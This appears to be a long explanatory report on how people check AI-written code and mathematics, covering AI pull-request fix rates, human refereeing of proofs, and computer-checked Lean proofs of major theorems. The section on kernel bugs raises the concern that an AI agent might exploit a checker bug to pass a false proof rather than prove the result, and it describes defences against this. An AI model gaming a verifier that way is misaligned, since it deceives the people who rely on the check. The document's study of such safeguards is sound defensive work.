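One explanation is that light human review was enough, because the AI wrote good code and automated reviewers caught many of the faults. Another is that the damage takes longer to appear or goes unrecorded, such as engineers no longer understanding their own system. The numbers are consistent with both explanations. If each pull request is as likely as before to need a later fix, doubling the number of pull requests doubles the number of fixes.

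Some companies that sell software for tracking developers report worse results. Faros AI, for example, found that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). Faros AI is a weak source because it sells a product for this problem, but its claim is worth testing independently.

### Faults that appear after merging

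Later fixes are the closest we have to a count of the errors that reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that fixed a change merged in the previous 30 days. They first selected fixes that edited the same files, then used people and an AI judge to determine whether each one repaired the earlier change.

Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests had needed such a repair. In a shorter period with data for both agents and people, the rates were 3.7% and 2.3%, respectively. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the repairs came in the first week, and the agent that had written the code submitted about 70% of them.

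The true number of faults is certainly higher, because 30 days is a short time and some bugs never lead to a fix. If the insurer had merged its renewal function in December 2026, this method would have counted it as sound. The study's pull requests date from before August 2025, so newer agents may do better.

Merged pull requests that later needed a repair looked nearly the same overall as those that didn't, so maintainers had few signs of which ones would fail. The best clue was the number of commits (separately saved sets of edits) it took to finish the change. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair.

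Some faults make code harder to maintain without stopping it from working. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents. Most of the new problems were "code smells", which are signs of poor design, but some were serious bugs. Differences between agents in the number of problems largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the amount of code changed, so larger changes mostly meant more problems.

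### Security flaws that wait for a person

AI can also find security flaws in existing code faster than people repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. Anthropic said at the time that the great majority of the flaws the model had found were not yet patched.

For each report, a maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, judge whether an attacker could reach it, write or check a fix, make sure the fix breaks nothing else, and release a new version. AI can help with all of these steps, but many projects have only a few people with the authority to accept a change, and some of those people are volunteers. Some of the flaws may also have been too recent for anyone to have fixed by April.

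### When a proof replaces reading

Formal verification can prove that a program is correct for every possible input. A programmer states in logic what the code must do, a person or an AI writes a proof that the code does it, and software such as Lean checks the proof. Nobody then has to read the code to check that it does what the programmer specified.

For the insurer's function, the specification might begin with "for every valid start date, the function returns a valid date". The AI's two lines fail this for 29 February, so trying to prove that they meet the specification would expose the fault even if nobody had thought of leap years.

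However, a function that always returns 1 January 2000 would also satisfy that specification. A better specification requires the function to return the same day and month in the following year, or 28 February if that date doesn't exist. Someone who knows the firm's contracts still has to check the 28 February rule, because a function could just as well be proved to meet a specification that required 1 March.

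Verified software has a good record. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate code into processor instructions, on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover.

Few programs are proved correct because writing the proofs takes so much work. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) proved the correctness of the core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools. AI that writes proofs can do much of this work, but people still have to read the specification. The most abstract version of seL4's specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the program.

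People also have to check the proof's assumptions. The original seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from mistakes in specifications and verification tools, and from wrong assumptions about the unverified software around the systems.

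A formal proof that code meets its specification can replace most line-by-line reading when the specification is stable and easier to judge than the code, as with a compiler, an encryption routine or a sorting function. It helps less with a booking website, where much of the specification depends on what customers find convenient and the owner changes it every month.

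## Mathematical proofs written for human readers

A mathematician who wants to rely on a proof written in English and symbols has to read it or trust someone who has, because nobody can run it like code. Journals ask referees, usually one or two unpaid specialists, to read the proof before publication.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman explains the work of checking a proof using the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a proof is a dialogue. A prover wants to establish a claim, and a sceptic doubts it until the argument leaves no choice.

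A referee checks whether each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones. Authors leave out steps they consider routine, so the referee has to fill the gaps, which can take a minute or a day. When the proof cites a theorem, the referee looks it up and checks that its conditions hold. A good referee also tests the argument as a whole, for example by asking whether the same reasoning would prove something known to be false.

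### One wrong sign

Suppose a proof divides by *x*² − 6*x* + 8, so the author must first show that this expression is never zero. The author mistakenly rewrites it as (*x* − 3)² + 1, which is always at least 1 because a square can't be negative. The correct form is (*x* − 3)² − 1, which is zero when *x* is 2 or 4. Even if the next hundred pages follow correctly from this step, they prove nothing about those two values.

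Each step in a proof may depend on all the earlier ones, so one error can undermine everything after it, whereas a biography with one wrong date still contains many correct facts. But an error can also be harmless. For example, a proof may claim that an expression is positive for every *x* when it is positive only for *x* above 5. If the proof only uses values above 5, the theorem still holds. The referee therefore has to find the error and then work out what depends on it.

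A long proof can easily contain an error even when its author is careful. If a proof needs all of its 500 steps and the author gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the whole proof has a 61% chance of being sound (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Random spot-checks help little, as with long factual texts, but specialists can do better because they know where arguments of a certain kind tend to fail.

For many proofs, only a handful of people know enough to check them. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the journal divided the manuscript among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, recalls in the documentary *The Proof* (1997) spending two months doing nothing but going through it line by line. Katz's questions exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took about a year to get round it, with help from a former student, Richard Taylor.

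### The Kepler referees

The best-known case of referees giving up is the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that he had completed with the help of a student, Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

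The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. *Does the Proof Stack Up?* (Szpiro, 2003) reports that after four years, the head of the panel said the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all of the computer calculations. An editor wrote to Hales that they never would, because they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the paper anyway in 2005.

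The 99% is how confident the referees were, and nobody measured how often such confidence is justified. The computer calculations also made this proof unusually hard to referee. Still, the panel ran out of stamina even though it had the right expertise and years to spend.

### How experts grade AI-written proofs

The grading of AI-written proofs is easiest to study with competition problems, because the proofs are short and the graders already know a solution. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had expert judges mark AI answers to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All but one of the models scored below 5%. Some answers called an essential step trivial and skipped it, leaving the kind of gap a referee has to stop and fill. Models have improved enormously since then, so the scores are out of date.

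*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 5,000 human verdicts on AI-written proofs. When two people judged whether the same proof was correct, they agreed about 90% of the time.

Mathematicians need a shared standard to agree on whether a proof is valid, even in elementary mathematics. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and those who accepted the argument mostly kept their verdict after hearing why others had rejected it.

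Research proofs are harder to grade. *First Proof* (2026) set AI systems ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own work. The mathematicians had never published their answers, so no AI could have seen them in training. Even with those answers, grading wasn't automatic, because a question can have several proofs and a grader has to follow whichever one the AI found.

Entrants to First Proof had a week, and the models solved over half of the problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The organisers didn't grade this first batch. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It at first believed its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after the organisers and other mathematicians commented.

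*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a second batch of ten problems, which the organisers ran as a formal benchmark. They tested four systems between March and June 2026. According to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), these were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs that coordinate many calls to a model. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof.

The system in *ProofCouncil* (2026) attempted ten problems, and referees judged six of its answers correct with at most minor revisions. They asked for major revisions to one answer, which made only partial progress, and rejected two. Technical failures kept the system from answering the remaining problem.

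*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to test AI proof-checkers. It left out the proofs from one of the four systems, which had many errors each, and kept the other 16. The referees had found 24 errors in 13 of these and none in the other three. These counts are probably consistent with the better verdicts on *ProofCouncil*, because a referee can find an error in a proof and still ask only for a minor revision.

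These reports served as the answer key, so errors that every referee missed weren't counted. The experiment therefore can't show what share of errors the referees caught. Researchers could measure that share by planting errors, as has been done with medical reviewers.

Expert approval can also be tentative or partial. *ProofCouncil* reports attempts at other open problems, including one solution that three outside specialists judged "likely correct". The mathematician who had posed the problem then worked with those specialists to verify most of the proof while they prepared a follow-up paper.

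Studies of AI-written proofs usually report verdicts and seldom the hours behind them, but the number of readers gives some idea of the effort. Few results get as many expert readers as an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about points in the plane. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI disproves the unit distance conjecture*, a summary from the training site DAIR.AI Academy.

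### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that this much computing costs between $100 and $1,000.

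According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the main result. The others needed human readers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without such code "could have issues".

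The first serious problem emerged within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one manuscript contained a sign error that invalidated its argument. Two others relied on the same faulty construction, so OpenAI withdrew all three. By 10 October, fourteen more manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level.

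Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn (0.4%), but that rate is weak evidence of how many were wrong, because after one day few people could have read more than a handful of them closely.

Checking also takes more work because the manuscripts depend on one another. One 62-page manuscript shows that no algorithm can decide whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions. It uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee who wants to be sure of that manuscript has to check all three or wait for someone else to do so.

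If a specialist needed one 40-hour week per manuscript, much less than Katz spent on part of Wiles's proof, reading all 722 once would take nearly 29,000 hours, or about 16 working years. At three hours per result, the model spent the equivalent of about 1,100 hours on the successful attempts. The 40-hour figure is a rough assumption, and the true reading time could be several times higher or lower, but it would have to fall to about an hour and a half per manuscript to match the model's time.

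Mathematicians expected to need years to make sense of the release, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises interviews by The Verge. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described three unattractive choices: read work that might be wrong, wait for others to read it, or wait for a version a computer can check. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read.

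A referee who gets stuck on a colleague's paper can write to the author, but outsiders couldn't use the model that produced OpenAI's 722 math papers (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

Referees also look for faults other than logical errors, such as failing to credit the source of an idea. In August 2026, OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages with several new results. Experts who studied it over the following days told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Even a correct proof can have this fault, and only someone who knows the recent literature will notice it.

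### A 940-page draft by one person

On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of prime numbers. The same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for about 12 years without AI. Mathematicians then had to check Masullo's draft.

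Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Brian Conrad of Stanford had been reading the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The original plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year, polish the text and show it to enough experts before announcing anything.

About eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (quoted in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Chinese news agency Cailianshe (财联社) reported in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) that one important calculation appeared to be wrong, another inference failed, and the part that should have delivered the final conclusion contained only placeholder text.

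Within ten days, about ninety people and their AI coding agents had translated the draft into a form a computer can check. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis, so the draft assumes what it sets out to prove.

The circular step matters far more than the number of false statements. Some of the 293 may be misprints or missing conditions that a specialist would correct without comment and an author could fix one by one, but repairing a circular argument takes a new idea.

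It is unfair to compare the eight hours AI took with the expert's months with the draft. Conrad, the expert, was reading to help Masullo improve it, and Masullo was still working through Conrad's extensive comments when Vakil posted the draft. Masullo said he knew it contained many errors and wasn't fit to circulate. Conrad was also only one reader, while the draft had many public readers with strong reasons to look for a fatal flaw.

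Even so, the case is good evidence that readers with AI can find serious faults in a long proof very quickly. But a referee can stop after finding one fatal error, and has to check the whole proof before approving it. So the quick rejection of Masullo's draft doesn't show how long readers would have needed to approve a sound proof of the same length.

### From producing proofs to digesting them

The mathematician Terence Tao thinks his field should change what it rewards. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he notes that most public debate has been about how capable AI is at research mathematics. If even modest claims about its ability were false, mathematicians could largely carry on as before. His proposal assumes that such claims are true and that proofs, once scarce, become abundant.

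In passages that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that mathematicians should care less about being the first to solve a problem and more about "proof digestion", which means explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof, and finally finding the version that belongs in textbooks. He considers this last stage the most valuable because it is when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

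Rewriting a proof more clearly reduces the time later readers need to check it. The first readers of a confusing 200-page proof may need months. If they turn it into a clear 40-page argument, the next reader may need days, and more people will be able to follow it. Refereeing alone doesn't save later readers this time, because a referee who approves a paper usually provides little more than a verdict.

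Understanding a proof can also lead to new results. OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture showed that *n* points in the plane can have more than *n*ᶜ pairs exactly one unit apart, for some unspecified exponent *c* above 1. The outside mathematicians published a digested version of the proof, and a follow-up paper soon showed that *c* can be 1.014. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could do many new things with those ideas, some of practical value.

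Aaronson adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to leave that to AI as well. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush through interesting ones. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more hopeful. In an essay that McBurnett discusses, they imagine AI agents that distil machine-found mathematics into a form people can follow, and mathematicians who interpret it.

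Mathematicians have had little career incentive to make proofs readable. Etingof and Gerovitch recall that William Thurston, a Fields medallist, described exposition and teaching as activities that earn no credit. Etingof and Gerovitch want these to become the activities that bring recognition. Until hiring committees and prize juries reward such work, a young mathematician who spends a year making an AI's proof readable helps the field but harms their own career.

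## Mathematical proofs written for a computer to check

When referees couldn't certify all of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, he set out to rewrite it in a form a computer could check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales estimates that this took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In 2026, AI systems began to write proofs of this kind in days or weeks.

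A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write formal proofs in a proof assistant, most often Lean. A small program inside it, called the kernel, checks each step, applying the same rules regardless of how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

As with verified programs, once the computer has accepted a proof, nobody has to read it to know that it is valid, but someone still has to read the statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, makes much of this reading easier. It holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, and human experts check what goes into it. A statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions can be very short, and its reader can rely on the experts' checks of those definitions.

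### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable account of the argument. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but said three days later that this figure was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026).

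The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from a known series of "trivial" zeros. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's proof also covers the same claim for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which encode how primes are distributed within evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7.

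Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, the people who develop Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), although nobody could yet explain it from end to end. Even Alpöge hadn't mastered large parts of it (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026).

The certificate answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published on the Xena blog on 12 November, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard wants anyone who relies on AI-written Lean code to ask first whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, then whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. A mathematician has to answer the first question, but computers can do most of the work on the other three.

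### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard shows how easily someone could misstate it in Lean, with an example equivalent to this one:

```lean
def fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Many mathematicians start the natural numbers, ℕ, at 1, but Lean starts them at 0. The statement that *x*³ + *y*³ ≠ *z*³ for all *x*, *y* and *z* in ℕ is therefore false in Lean, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed.

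Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author tries to fix the problem with zero by requiring that *x* be positive, but types *x* < 0 instead of *x* > 0. No natural number is below zero, so the statement no longer makes a claim about any number, and Lean's kernel would accept a very short proof of it. A person who read the statement would notice the mistake.

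The person checking needs to know the mathematics and a little Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports being able to check with confidence, after about ten hours of classes, that an AI had formalised Taylor's own papers correctly. Taylor claims to have probably been the worst student on the course. But someone unfamiliar with the papers might need longer, because authors know exactly what their theorems are supposed to be.

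The statement of the Riemann hypothesis took little work to check because it was already in Mathlib. It requires the real part of *s* to be 1/2 for every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero, except the trivial zeros and the point *s* = 1, where the function is infinite. A reader still has to remember that *n* starts at 0 in Lean, which is why Mathlib writes the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on) as −2(*n* + 1). Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

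The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced that its staff and dozens of AI agents had formalised it in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026).

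The list includes 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Mathlib doesn't yet define most of them. Axiom's statement therefore depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

| Theorem | Lean code in the proof | What a person has to check in the statement |
|---|---|---|
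| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million lines | A line or two of arithmetic |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million lines | One short definition, already in Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | None (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines of definitions |

How much a person has to read depends on how much of the subject Mathlib already covers, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Kemerer and Paulk's study of code review gives 200 lines an hour as a careful reading pace. At that pace, the definitions for the simple groups would take 28 hours to read, and those for the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, would take at least 50. Dense mathematical definitions may well take longer than ordinary code. But people only have to do this work once. If Mathlib's reviewers accept a definition of the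 sporadic groups, the next theorem about them will take much less time to check.

In the meantime, Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the programmers had made a mistake in defining a sporadic group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible to prove. This argument gives less protection against a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

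Some formal statements are accurate but state a different theorem from the paper's main one. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. A reader who assumed that a computer had checked the main theorem of every paper with Lean code would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

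### Does the code compile?

A computer compiles Lean code by working out every detail the author left implicit and passing the result to the kernel. The person running it needs no knowledge of the mathematics but may need a very large computer.

Before Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, it asked Buzzard to look at the code, which its AI had written in 11 days. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles and could in principle delete files. The machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib, he writes in *FLT* (2026).

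Outside checkers of the Riemann proof did not have to depend on the hardware of the company making the claim. Dozens of people compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished compiling all 175,187 files on the day of the announcement, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein did the same on servers at the University of Waterloo and describes the result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent from the same company as the proof, but the compiler and the kernels give the verdict, which does not depend on Claude's judgement. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that others can repeat the run.

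Sutherland put the exported proof online, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can check it without compiling anything.

### Does it prove the theorem as stated?

Code that compiles may still prove less than it seems to. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, so authors can work on one part before finishing another. A theorem can look complete while something it depends on contains a "sorry". An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part. A single command reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms.

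The listing doesn't catch a change of meaning. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a file could display a line that looks exactly like the Riemann hypothesis but stands for something trivial. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends a tool called comparator for any proof that might be deceptive, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

The person checking the proof first writes a "challenge" file, which contains the statement with a "sorry" in place of the proof and uses only libraries that person trusts. Comparator compiles the AI's code in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, which can no longer run commands. It then tests whether the exported theorem is identical to the one in the challenge, including every definition that either uses. Finally, it confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, then sends it to one or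 more kernels.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows why it helps to compare the whole statement. The argument that Anthropic's AI formalised works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier formalisation by other mathematicians covers the smaller primes. Someone reading the code would have to confirm that the two parts leave no gap. The finished theorem passed when Buzzard ran comparator on it.

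For the Riemann proof, the challenge file used only Mathlib. Two independently written tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and Sutherland verified that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The human work was small, since someone only had to write a short file and start the programs, but some of the programs ran for a long time. According to Maier, Lean's own kernel was still working through the complete export on 22 November, a day after the certificate. It had already accepted every file separately.

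### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

A bug in the kernel might let it accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to undermine every proof the kernel checks, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every other statement.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's front end does check that part, but the code had sent the definition straight to the kernel.

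The usual protection against such bugs is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative, also accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug. Its developer had already fixed that bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that independent kernels are still a safeguard, since it took two different bugs for the false disproof to get past both, but that people have to keep them current.

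Kernel bugs had been rare for years. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, attributes the sudden run of them to AI models becoming very good at finding bugs (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). Some people feared that an AI agent would find it easier to exploit a bug than to write a difficult proof. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

In response, Breitner had Claude write a kernel, con-leche, under his close supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. An invalid proof that both kernels accept would probably have to exploit the same mistake in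 two separate compilers. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if it had affected the checking of that particular proof.

These tools were barely two months old when Alpöge released the Riemann proof. They mattered more than usual for this proof because some of its code skips Lean's front-end checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. On the day of the release, nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron returned no verdict because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof. By the next day, the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted it.

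The logic behind Lean could still be unsound, every kernel could share a bug, or the sandbox could leak. These risks are all unlikely, and none is specific to the Riemann proof. The most ordinary remaining risk is a mistake in the challenge file, which raises the first question again.

Almost anyone with the hardware can now run several kernels with one command. Very few people can build or repair a kernel, but every Lean proof relies on their work, so it adds almost no effort to checking any single proof. Project size may be the bigger problem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that the current method of exporting proofs to outside kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. One project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion lines.

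### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Many AI-written results consist of a paper for people and Lean code for a computer. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that a successful check of the code should not be treated as a check of the paper, because an AI that has to produce Lean code that compiles can prove the theorem differently from the paper.

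Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At *x* = 0, this factorisation gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The AI used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who looked only at the result of the check wouldn't know that the written argument is still wrong.

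Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a major result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and released a paper and Lean code. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest estimate in the Lean code requires five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different method.

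Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves it, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The mismatches matter to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate in new work. No computer has checked that estimate, so someone first has to referee the paper in the usual way.

They also prove that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, as a faithful translation would require. This worst-case result doesn't measure how often translations go wrong in practice, and a careful author can remove much of the ambiguity. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the papers in OpenAI's October release differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways.

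Formalisation can reveal errors in a written proof when the people doing it record where they had to depart from the text. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found many small slips in the published articles, such as errors in tables and missing conditions. It also had to resolve 34 deviations that were more serious. It plans to publish the list, which may be more useful than the 43 million lines of code to mathematicians who still work from those articles.

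The Riemann proof avoids the problem of mismatches because, as Torres points out, it had no written version that could differ from the code.

### Whether a proof that nobody understands is enough

Some critics fault the Riemann proof for lacking a written version. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, distinguishes a proof from other evidence, such as a colleague's word that a theorem is true. You have to trust the colleague, but you can in principle follow a proof yourself. This works only if people can understand the proof and share it with one another. Nobody can do that with the Riemann proof's 17 million lines of code, so in their view it falls short of what mathematicians want from a proof.

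Hales had taken a different position in October, before the Riemann proof appeared. Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that standard, a proof that several independent kernels have accepted is better than one that a few referees have read.

De Toffoli and Duede's argument is more convincing about what mathematicians lose when software checks a proof than about how they come to believe theorems. Very few people have followed Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in full. Most accept it because they trust the specialists who did, as De Toffoli and Duede concede is common in practice. Someone who runs con-leche on the Riemann proof trusts software instead, and the software is probably less likely to miss an error. But the specialists who read Wiles's proof also came away with ideas they could use elsewhere,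 and nobody gets those from learning that a kernel accepted a proof.

The verdict alone is also more useful when there was more doubt beforehand. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, so he thinks mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about it from Anthropic's formal proof. He was impressed that an AI could formalise thousands of pages in 11 days. He is continuing his own formalisation, which follows a more modern proof and includes a document to help people explore it. For Navier–Stokes, by contrast, Avigad and colleagues found the written proof mostly incomprehensible, and they credit the Lean version with a key role in settling whether the result was right.

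Avigad and colleagues also doubt that code nobody can read has much further use. One team was formalising a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company's AI finished first. The team tried to clean up the AI's code so that other people could build on it, but found it better to throw the code away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI.

The two sides agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true but disagree about what else a proof should provide, which depends on who is using it. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding Alpöge's code. But a mathematician who hopes to extend the method to other functions needs the ideas behind it, and Scott Aaronson expects distilling them to take years.

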